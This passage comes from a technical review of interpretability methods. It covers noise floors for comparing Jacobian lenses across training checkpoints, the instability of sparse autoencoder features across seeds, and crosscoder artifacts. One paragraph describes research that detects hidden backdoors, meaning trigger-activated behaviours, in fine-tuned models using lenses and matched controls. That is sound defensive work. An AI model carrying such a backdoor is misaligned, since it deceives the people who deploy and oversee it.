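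The subtraction is correct only if the code sums over the positions $u$. The formula above averages over them, but Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the reference code sums. If it averaged, the pass-through would appear in only one of many terms, so subtracting a full $v$ would leave a large negative copy of $v$ in both vectors and inflate the cosine again.

### The floor for the Olmo 3 series

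Lenses refit on samples of 25 prompts had a cosine of 0.9870, and lenses from checkpoints 1,814 steps apart had a cosine of 0.9735. If each checkpoint's lens was fit on its own prompts, an unchanged model would also have scored about 0.9870. In that case, subtracting the two cosines leaves 0.0135 of change beyond the noise. Dividing 0.9735 by 0.9870 instead gives a corrected cosine of 0.986, which is an angle of 9.5 degrees rather than the measured 13.2.

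If both checkpoints used the same prompts, the refit cosine of 0.9870 is too low a reference. It implies $v = 0.0132$. If the errors at the two checkpoints have correlation $q$, the earlier formula for shared prompts gives an unchanged model a score of $(1+qv)/(1+v)$, and the corrected cosine is $0.9735(1+v) - qv$.

| Correlation of the errors, $q$ | Expected cosine if nothing changed | Excess change | Corrected angle |
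|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate prompts) | 0.9870 | 0.0135 | 9.5° |
| 0.5 | 0.9935 | 0.0200 | 11.5° |
| 0.9 | 0.9987 | 0.0252 | 13.0° |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.0265 | 13.3° |

Sharing prompts could therefore nearly double the excess change. The dataset page describes a single set of 25 documents, which suggests, but doesn't state, that every checkpoint used them. The page also advises against interpreting any drift smaller than its floor. With shared prompts that advice is too cautious, because real changes smaller than 0.0130 could be detectable. The page also lists 0.9735 as part of the floor, which would make the floor a neighbouring-checkpoint null that includes real movement over 1,814 steps.

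The page also does not specify whether these two cosines are raw or have the identity part removed. Removing it takes away a large component that the refits share and leaves the noise unchanged, so the cosine between refits falls. With $m = 0.98$, a raw refit cosine of 0.987 becomes about 0.974. A researcher who removed the identity part, measured 0.974 between two checkpoints and compared it with a raw floor of 0.987 would wrongly report a change.

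In either case, the evidence for movement comes from one pair of samples at one checkpoint. The 32 directions don't count as 32 refits because they share the same prompts. Refits at an early checkpoint could also be noisier than refits at a late one.

### Getting a better floor from the same prompts

Because the lens is an average, a researcher can calculate the floor without running the model again. Let $a_i$ be the value of $J^\top v - v$ from prompt $i$ at the first checkpoint, and $b_j$ the value from prompt $j$ at the second. The corrected cosine is

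$$\hat{c} = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} a_i \cdot b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne j} a_i \cdot a_j}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne j} b_i \cdot b_j}}.$$

Every term pairs two different prompts, so their errors are independent and average to zero. This is the earlier advice to leave out pairs that share a sample, applied to single prompts. It works even if both checkpoints used the same prompts, and it doesn't require knowing $q$. The bootstrap described earlier gives an interval if it resamples prompts instead of whole fits. With 32 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the stored values take about half a megabyte per prompt.

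Using more prompts also helps, and computing only a few fixed directions makes this feasible. Running 32 directions on 1,000 prompts takes 32,000 backward passes, less than a third of the 102,400 needed for a full Jacobian on 25 prompts.

Researchers who fit full matrices often split the prompts between machines and merge the results, which the reference code, *jacobian-lens*, supports. If they keep the separate parts, each serves as a refit with no extra computation. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* publishes the merged lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters, along with the two halves, each fitted on 125 prompts. The median CKA between the halves is 0.997 across layers. That figure isn't comparable with the Olmo cosines, and a median can hide a few poorly estimated layers.

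Other published checks are weaker substitutes for a floor. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used the same 1,000 prompts for all its models and tracked how much the running average moved as prompts were added. The last shift was at most 0.016 for one family of lenses. But a running average moves little late in a fit even if it is still far from the true value. If the shift covers the last 100 of 1,000 prompts, it is about a third of the remaining error. If it covers only the last prompt, it is about a thirtieth.

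Good readouts are not enough either. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which reports an independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, also considers 10 prompts enough. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the broad pattern of similarity between layers looked much the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000.

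Ten prompts may be too few for comparing checkpoints. If the noise in the Olmo series scales as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, two lenses fitted on separate sets of 10 prompts would have a cosine of 0.968. That is lower than the 0.9735 between the two checkpoints, so a researcher could not tell this change from noise. With 100 prompts, refits would have a cosine of 0.997 and the change would be clear.

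### Mistakes that look like noise

The creator of the Olmo series made four wrong attempts before matching a published lens, and every one gave plausible numbers. One mistake was to record the activation entering a block instead of the one leaving it. This produces the neighbouring layer's Jacobian, which matched the published lens at a cosine of 0.96. A researcher could easily attribute the remaining 0.04 to a small sample of prompts. If only one of two checkpoints had this error, it could create a difference larger than the real change between them. Refits would not reveal the error, because they would all repeat it.

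The correct code reproduced the published lens for Qwen3.5-4B at 0.9984, so 0.96 was too low. Testing the code against a known lens is a good first step before comparing checkpoints. A second test is to compute the Jacobian from the target layer to itself, which should be exactly the identity.

Published lenses also follow different conventions. The Olmo series measures effects on the second-to-last layer and skips the first 4 positions of each prompt. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* measures them on the last layer and skips the first 16. The Olmo series also averages within each prompt before averaging over prompts, since pooling all positions would give long prompts more weight.

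The choice of target can affect a lens far more than the choice of data. *JLD* (2026), a study of how similar two images look, fitted Jacobian lenses to a vision model. Lenses fitted on halves of a 100-image set overlapped with the full lens by 0.935 to 0.963, where 1 means they pick out the same subspace. Two halves would overlap less with each other, since each shares its images with the full set. Measuring effects on the next block instead of the final output lowered the overlap with the full lens to 0.510.

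On GPT-2, the lens's readouts can be sensitive to such choices. In an informal replication on GPT-2 small, fitting on 150 prompts instead of 30 made almost no difference, but skipping more of each prompt's opening mattered much more. The typical rank of the model's own next token in early layers was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32. Even with 32 skipped, the logit lens did better at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from skipping opening positions in Sonnet 4.5, so the effect of this setting may depend heavily on the model.

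*Anthropic's J-Lens* also found that the raw lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token on GPT-2 medium. Adding a multiple of the identity, to give $J + \lambda I$, improved the predictions at every layer, and at layer 12 the adjusted lens scored 0.294 against 0.275 for the logit lens. The adjustment helps when reading words from the lens, but it can make unrelated lenses look more similar. In the example with $m = 0.98$, a $\lambda$ of 1 would raise the cosine between two unrelated lenses from 0.51 to 0.81. Researchers should therefore compare lenses before adding $\lambda I$.

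### Refitting the lens or carrying it over

Let $A$ and $B$ be two checkpoints. When each has its own lens, the difference between their readings before the final decoding step has two parts:

$$J_B h_B - J_A h_A = J_A(h_B - h_A) + (J_B - J_A)h_B.$$

The first part is the change in the activations, read through the old lens. The second part is the change in the lens, which includes the refit noise. If the model hasn't changed but the two fits used different prompts, only the second part is nonzero. Decoding can add a third difference, because training may also change the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

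| What the researcher changes | What the comparison measures | Refit noise |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | Whether the old lens finds different content | None if the model is unchanged |
| Lens only | Whether later layers use the same activations differently | Yes |
| Decoder only | Whether the final normalisation or unembedding changed | None |
| All three | Whether each model's own readouts differ | Yes |

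In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) built a lens from the Olmo 3 7B base model and 616 text sequences. Dalton then applied the same lens to the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning as they worked through long additions. The test set was 30 places where a model added a carried digit.

The effect of the choice of decoder depended on the position. Just before the carried digit, the digit's median rank in the layer-23 readout was 1,136, 33,643 and 49,591 at the three stages when each model used its own decoder, but 1.5, 2 and 2 when every model used the base model's decoder. A researcher who looked only at the first set of ranks might conclude that post-training had erased the digit from the activations. Just before the result of the addition, both decoders gave median ranks of 1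 to 2.

Dalton therefore used the base decoder to compare stages. With it, readouts changed much more between supervised fine-tuning and preference training than between preference training and reinforcement learning. Refit noise can't explain this, because every stage used the same lens. The ordering could still depend on which base lens Dalton used. Repeating the analysis with base lenses fitted on other prompts would test that.

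A lens carried over from another checkpoint doesn't show why a readout changed. For the sum 6 + 8 + 1, Dalton's lens gave the subtotal 14 a probability of 0.368 in the base model and 0.030 in the final one. The final model may represent the subtotal more weakly, or its later layers may read it from a different direction. Fitting a lens to the final model would help distinguish these explanations. If the new lens restored the probability by more than the usual variation between refits, the final model would still represent the subtotal, but in a different form. If it didn't, a weaker representation would be more likely, though the new lens could also have missed the subtotal.

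Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, reading both the same way. They told each model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" ranked among the top five in 93% of trials for the post-trained model and 17% for the base model. They reported no refit floor, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the choice of 1,000 prompts. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial for both models, so the lens worked on both. The failure words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

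A carried lens has no refit noise, but it still needs a null for the effects of the training itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the base model's lens to translate the weight changes from fine-tuning into words, to find hidden backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger switches on). For each backdoored model they also trained a control on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Comparison with the controls ruled out two results that had looked like detections against the base model alone. One came from using the weight changes to search for the trigger. The trigger ranked just as high in the control, so fine-tuning had taught both models to recognise it whether or not it did anything.

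## Separately trained sparse dictionaries

Two lenses fitted to one model may differ slightly in every entry, but each entry means the same thing in both. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no such shared layout, and many features in one SAE have no counterpart in another, even when both are trained on the same checkpoint. Refits of the Olmo lenses had a cosine similarity of 0.987, whereas two refits of a large SAE may share less than a third of their features.

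### Training and matching

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive activation, and a training penalty reduces their sum. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

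The order of the features is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Feature 5 in one dictionary therefore has no particular connection with feature 5 in another, and comparing the dictionaries column by column would find almost no similarity even if their features were identical.

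There are two common ways to pair features. One-to-one assignment gives each feature a different partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each feature its most similar counterpart, so several features can share a partner. Under either rule, the match rate is the share of features whose cosine similarity to their partner is above a threshold, usually 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees).

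The choice of matching rule matters little when the dictionaries are the same size. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matches with both rules. When the sizes differ, the rules can give very different results. If one dictionary has 4,096 features and the other has 131,072, one-to-one assignment can match at most about 3% of the larger one, however similar the models are.

### How many features come back

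Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

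Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and again changed only the starting weights. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated each of its features' reappearance probability, which is the share of the other $N = 95$ SAEs that contain a match:

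$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the anchor, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in SAE $k$. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all features is the match rate between refits, which was about 0.75.

Few features were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable. The same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights produced hardly any stable features, so the stability comes from something the model learned.

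Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, and they tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the features' effect by deleting some from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Deleting many unstable features only slightly worsened the reconstruction and the next-word predictions, while deleting far fewer stable features worsened both much more. These effects are averages over ordinary web text, so a rare feature could still be important in the few texts where it is active.

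The unstable features' directions lie mostly in a lower-dimensional part of activation space that is much the same from one SAE to the next, so these features are not merely noise. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated how this can happen with a simulated 32-dimensional dataset built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Many other sets of directions can represent the plane about as well as the original 20, and each SAE learned a different set. The simulation doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same origin.

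### What moves the match rate

Smaller dictionaries are usually more repeatable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained an SAE on them with five seeds. The SAE has only 15 features, each standing for a kind of reasoning step. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched between two seeds. The average cosine was 0.886, so even with so few features, refits typically differ by about 28 degrees.

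In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added a long tail of narrower ones. Since common features were more likely to persist, a wide dictionary probably has a low match rate because so many of its features are rare.

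The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of equal size on five collections of text, some of which overlapped, and 26% to 59% of the features matched between collections. The order of the data also has a large effect. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and counted matches at a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9. The match rate was 0.198 when both the starting weights and the order differed, and 0.300 when only the order differed. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, kept the order fixed, so their match rates leave out this source of variation.

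| Study | Features in the dictionary | What differed between refits | Cosine threshold | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | Seed | 0.7 | 93% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Starting weights | 0.7 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | Starting weights | 0.7, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,072 | Starting weights | 0.7, encoder and decoder | 30% |
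| Peng and colleagues | 16,384 | Training text | 0.7 | 26–59% |
| Li | 2,048 | Starting weights and data order | 0.9 | 31% |
| Li | 16,384 | Starting weights and data order | 0.9 | 20% |
| Li | 16,384 | Data order | 0.9 | 30% |

The rows differ in model, layer and matching rule as well as width, so they don't isolate the effect of width. Li's two widths come closer to doing so. The narrower SAEs matched more often than the wider ones despite having about half as much training, but they also kept fewer features active per token (25 instead of 32), which tends to raise the match rate.

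Longer training generally makes SAEs more alike, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share was about 10% after a billion tokens and levelled off near 8% at 10 billion. When Li repeatedly trained SAEs on just 12,288 activation vectors, almost none of their features matched.

The type of SAE also has a large effect on feature stability. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of the features in a ReLU SAE were unstable, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with about as many active features. The ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, and the TopK SAE explained 89%. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, had 3.4% unstable features and explained 88% of the variance. Giving up some explained variance for more stable features may be worthwhile when comparing checkpoints.

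A published match rate therefore can't replace refits made with the same recipe as the comparison, including its training budget. If the main dictionaries match at 0.27 between checkpoints but briefly trained refits on the same checkpoint match at only 0.20, the estimated change in the model will be negative.

### From match rate to turnover

Suppose two refits at one checkpoint have a match rate of $m_0 = 0.30$, and dictionaries from two checkpoints have a hypothetical rate of $m_1 = 0.27$. A researcher who ignores the floor would report that 73% of the features disappeared, but 70% would have had no match even if the model had not changed.

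The correction for cosines doesn't apply to match rates, but a counting argument gives a different one. Suppose a share $S$ of the first dictionary's features survives in the model, and a new dictionary recovers each survivor with the same probability as before, $m_0$. Chance matches at a cosine of 0.7 are negligible in thousands of dimensions. Then

$$m_1 \approx S\,m_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S \approx \frac{m_1}{m_0} = \frac{0.27}{0.30} = 0.90.$$

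Estimated turnover falls from 73% to 10%.

The 10% turnover estimate is quite uncertain. If both match rates have a standard error of 0.01, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The standard errors should come from resampling whole dictionaries, because treating the 131,072 features as independent observations ignores the variation between training runs and would give a standard error of about 0.001.

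The two checkpoints can also have different refit match rates, say 0.30 at the first and 0.36 at the second. A surviving feature is matched only if it appears in the dictionary trained on the second checkpoint, so we divide the cross-checkpoint match rate by the second refit rate. The share of old features that survived is then 0.27/0.36, or 75%. Dividing by 0.30 instead gives the share of the second checkpoint's features that already existed at the first, about 90%. Both calculations assume dictionaries of equal size.

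### Why the ratio can mislead

The weak point is the assumption that survival has nothing to do with how easily an SAE recovers a feature. Let $p_i$ be the reappearance probability of feature $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the feature survives and 0 if it doesn't. If survivors remain as easy to recover as before, the ratio is

$$\frac{m_1}{m_0} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

This is an average of survival weighted by each feature's reappearance probability, so it mostly reflects the stable features.

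In an extreme case, 30% of features always reappear and 70% never do. A match rate of 0.27 then means that a tenth of the stable features disappeared, but gives no information about the unstable ones. True turnover could be anywhere from 3%, if every unstable feature survived, to 73%, if none did. The GPT-2 dictionaries are less extreme but have the same problem. If fine-tuning removed all the unstable features, about a tenth of the dictionary, the match rate would fall from 0.75 by at most 0.005.

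Turnover can also look too high. If fine-tuning makes a concept rarer in the text used to train the second SAE, that SAE is less likely to learn a feature for it, even if the model still represents the concept the same way. The missing feature is then counted in the ratio as a disappearance. The same error can affect studies that count the births and deaths of features over training.

The cosine threshold also turns a gradual rotation into a sudden loss. Suppose that noise alone gives a feature a cosine of 0.75 between refits. Under the noise model used for probes, a true rotation of 21 degrees lowers its cosine between checkpoints below the threshold of 0.7. A feature with a refit cosine of 0.97 can rotate by 43 degrees and still match. The noisier feature is more likely to be counted as gone after the same rotation. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds helps show whether features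 disappeared or only rotated.

### Comparing only the stable features

One remedy is to compare only features that reliably reappear. The researcher trains several SAEs at the first checkpoint, keeps the features of one SAE that have matches in all or nearly all of the others, and looks for them in dictionaries from the second checkpoint. Nearly all of these features should reappear if nothing has changed, so a missing one is much stronger evidence of change than a missing feature from the full dictionary.

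The selected features need their own noise floor because selection makes them look more stable than they are. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.8 has a 41% chance of matching in all four refits, but it will still be missing from a fifth refit one time in five. An extra SAE trained at the first checkpoint and kept out of the selection provides this floor. If 93% of the selected features match in the extra SAE and 84% match at the second checkpoint, about 90% of them survived (0.84/0.93). This ratio is more trustworthy than the earlier one because the selected features have similar reappearance probabilities.

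With four refits for selection, this design requires six SAEs at the first checkpoint and at least one at the second, instead of two in total. The result would also cover less than a third of the dictionary on Llama 3 8B, where about 70% of the features had no counterpart in even one other SAE. Some of the excluded features would be worth keeping, since Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched features had clear interpretations.

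Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries out of stable features. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and trained the resulting dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Some features became less stable during the short training, so reappearance probabilities have to be measured again after it.

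### Comparing subspaces

If SAEs divide the same region of activation space in different ways, it makes sense to compare the regions. Researchers can take a group of features from one dictionary, find the main directions they span, and measure how much of the corresponding group in another dictionary lies within that span. For GPT-2's unstable features, the main directions from one SAE described another SAE's features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did.

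The chance level for this comparison is high. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable features effectively fill 59% to 65% of the available dimensions. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so a score of 0.70 between checkpoints would be only slightly above chance. The method also compares whole subspaces rather than individual features, so it can show that a subspace changed but not which concept appeared or disappeared.

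Li rebuilt each feature of one SAE from a few features of another. Only 20% of the directions had a single close counterpart, but 71% could be rebuilt from combinations of up to 32 features at the same accuracy, equivalent to a cosine of 0.9. When Li rotated the second dictionary at random, the share fell to zero, so the chance level is much lower than for subspaces. Many features that seem to vanish between refits are therefore still present as combinations of other features.

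This worked much less well for the encoder, where combinations reproduced only 24% of the directions. A feature's decoder direction determines what it adds to the activations, and its encoder direction determines when the feature is active, so recovering the decoder direction doesn't guarantee recovering the encoder direction.

### Matching on activations

Researchers can instead pair features by when they are active. They run both checkpoints on the same text and correlate the activations of each feature in one dictionary with those of each feature in the other. This makes it possible to match a feature whose direction has rotated, which would appear lost under cosine similarity. Using both measures helps to distinguish features that rotated from features that disappeared.

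Matching features by activation can yield fewer matches than matching them by direction. In the embedding models, 60% to 66% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs persisted in every larger SAE when matched by activation, compared with 69% to 73% when matched by direction.

Features with similar directions can have different effects on a model's output. Li (2026), *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model's activations, then separately removed the feature matched to it in another SAE. The two removals counted as equivalent if their effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. No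 pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

A cheaper comparison predicted most of these results. It measures the relative squared difference between what two features add to the activations:

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of their activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Two features with nearly the same direction ($c = 0.95$) and equal activation sizes ($r = 1$) still differ by 0.67 if $\rho$ is 0.7, well above Li's limit of 0.25. This rule made 23 to 34 wrong predictions per 2,560 pairs, while a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines made 57 to 86. The SAEs in this study had up to 552 active features per image patch, so the pass rates may not carry over to sparser dictionaries for language models.

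The drawback of activation matching is that the result depends on the text. An unstable GPT-2 feature is active on about 180 tokens in 100,000, so a small sample gives a noisy correlation. Fine-tuning may also lower the correlation by changing when a feature is active without removing it. The floor should use refits matched on the same text.

### Starting each SAE from the previous one

A warm start, in which each checkpoint's SAE begins as a copy of the previous checkpoint's, largely avoids the matching problem. Feature 5 in the new SAE starts as feature 5 in the old one, so the researcher can follow it directly. A warm start also takes less training than training each SAE from scratch.

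However, if the model stops using a feature, the old direction may remain in the dictionary because little in the new data moves it. A new concept has to take over an existing feature, which then appears to have changed meaning. The chain also depends on the first SAE's arbitrary choice of features, so a researcher should repeat the chain from several different first SAEs before making claims about particular features.

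The right floor for such a chain is the null-step control described earlier, not the match rate between independent refits. An unchanged model might give a match rate of 0.30 with independent SAEs and 0.95 with a warm start. A rate of 0.80 would then look like remarkable stability if compared with 0.30, but a clear change if compared with 0.95.

Sharing a random seed can have a weaker version of the same effect, often without the researcher noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. In Li's language-model experiment, sharing starting weights raised the match rate from 0.198 to 0.300 even though the data order differed. If a researcher uses the default seed for both checkpoints but changes it between the refits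 that measure the floor, the checkpoints will therefore look too similar. Using a different seed for every SAE removes this bias. The researcher can instead give every SAE the same starting weights and vary only the data, both between checkpoints and between refits, but the result then applies only to those starting weights.

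## Dictionaries fitted jointly or carried over

A warm start keeps features in the same order by copying one dictionary into the next. A crosscoder keeps them in order by learning one set of features for both checkpoints at once. Each feature has a single activation per token, which depends on both models' activation vectors, and a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^A \cdot h^A + e_j^B \cdot h^B + b_j\right), \qquad \hat{h}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + b^B.$$

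Here $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' activations for the same token, $e_j$ is an encoder direction and $d_j$ is a decoder direction. Feature 5 is the same feature in both models, so features don't need to be matched across models. The angle between $d_5^A$ and $d_5^B$ shows whether the feature rotated, and their lengths show how strongly each model uses it.

The usual measure of exclusivity is the relative decoder norm, $\|d_j^B\| / (\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|)$. It is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for a feature found only in model B. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, uses a slightly different version:

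$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^B\| - \|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right).$$

The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. If B's decoder is five times as long as A's, the first gives 0.83 and the second 0.90, so a cut-off chosen for one doesn't suit the other.

### How an L1 penalty makes shared features look exclusive

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and called a feature "chat-only" if $\Delta_j$ was at least 0.9. Original crosscoders keep activations sparse with an L1 penalty proportional to $\sum_j f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$. This penalty can make a feature look chat-only even when both models have it.

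One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 10 units to the chat model's activations and 3 to the base model's. For a true contribution $C$, the crosscoder chooses the value $c$ that minimises

$$(C - c)^2 + \lambda c,$$

which is $C - \lambda/2$, or zero if $C$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 6$, the chat contribution shrinks from 10 to 7 and the base contribution from 3 to 0. The correct $\Delta_j$ is 0.85, but the measured value is 1, as if the base model lacked the concept.

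An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end is less prone to this. Its penalty uses the length of the joint decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, so the pressure to shrink the base part fades as that part approaches zero. The crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths, so the pressure stays constant.

The other is latent decoupling, in which a shared concept splits into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. A shared feature with activation $\alpha$ incurs a penalty of $\alpha(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$. Two features with the same activation, one with only the base decoder and one with only the chat decoder, give the same reconstruction for the same total penalty, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

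Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so the models share the direction but differ in when they use it.

### Latent scaling

To test whether a chat-only feature is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues measure how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that fits best:

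$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2.$$

They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

Two variants of the fit identify the cause of a high ratio. Fitting the feature to the error of the base reconstruction detects complete shrinkage, because the missing contribution ends up in that error. Fitting it to the base reconstruction detects latent decoupling, because other features have already supplied the contribution. For comparison, Minder and colleagues ran both variants on features that the crosscoder classed as shared.

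The table counts features with $\Delta_j$ of at least 0.9 as exclusive to the later model, and those with $\nu_j$ above 0.6 as false. It also includes BatchTopK crosscoders, which replace the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active features.

| Models compared | Exclusive features, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
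| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The false share is highest for the two narrower kinds of training, presumably because they created fewer new features. These are also the comparisons where a researcher would most want to know whether a few new features are real.

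### What BatchTopK changes

For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ activations that are largest after scaling each by the sum of its feature's decoder lengths. It doesn't penalize those lengths, so nothing pushes a weak base decoder to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the $nk$ places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

On Gemma, this reduced the number of chat-only features from 3,176 to 134, although the models and layer were the same and both crosscoders had about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder did not capture more of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues used each crosscoder's features to turn base activations into approximate chat activations, then ran the rest of the chat model on them. Both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions.

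They repeated this with only the top or bottom half of 3,176 features ranked by $\Delta_j$. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over nine early tokens of the response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so ranking by $\Delta_j$, which was supposed to identify the chat model's new features, was uninformative. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead of $\Delta_j$ worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

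The figure of 134 is probably too low. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features with scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder, so the 0.9 cut-off misses some features that would pass the latent scaling test. BatchTopK also favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, even if the second represents an important change.

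These counts also have no refit floor, since each comes from one crosscoder. A separately trained L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma models and layer had only 265 chat-only features. It was smaller, with 16,384 features instead of 73,728, and its training text lacked the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. About 40% of the 134 BatchTopK features are active mainly on those markers, so the choice of training text may greatly affect the count.

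The sparsity method also affects how much features appear to rotate. With L1, 90% of shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, compared with 61% with BatchTopK.

### Comparing a model with itself

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are too small and rare to contribute much to the reconstruction error. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features and add a loss that trains those features to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

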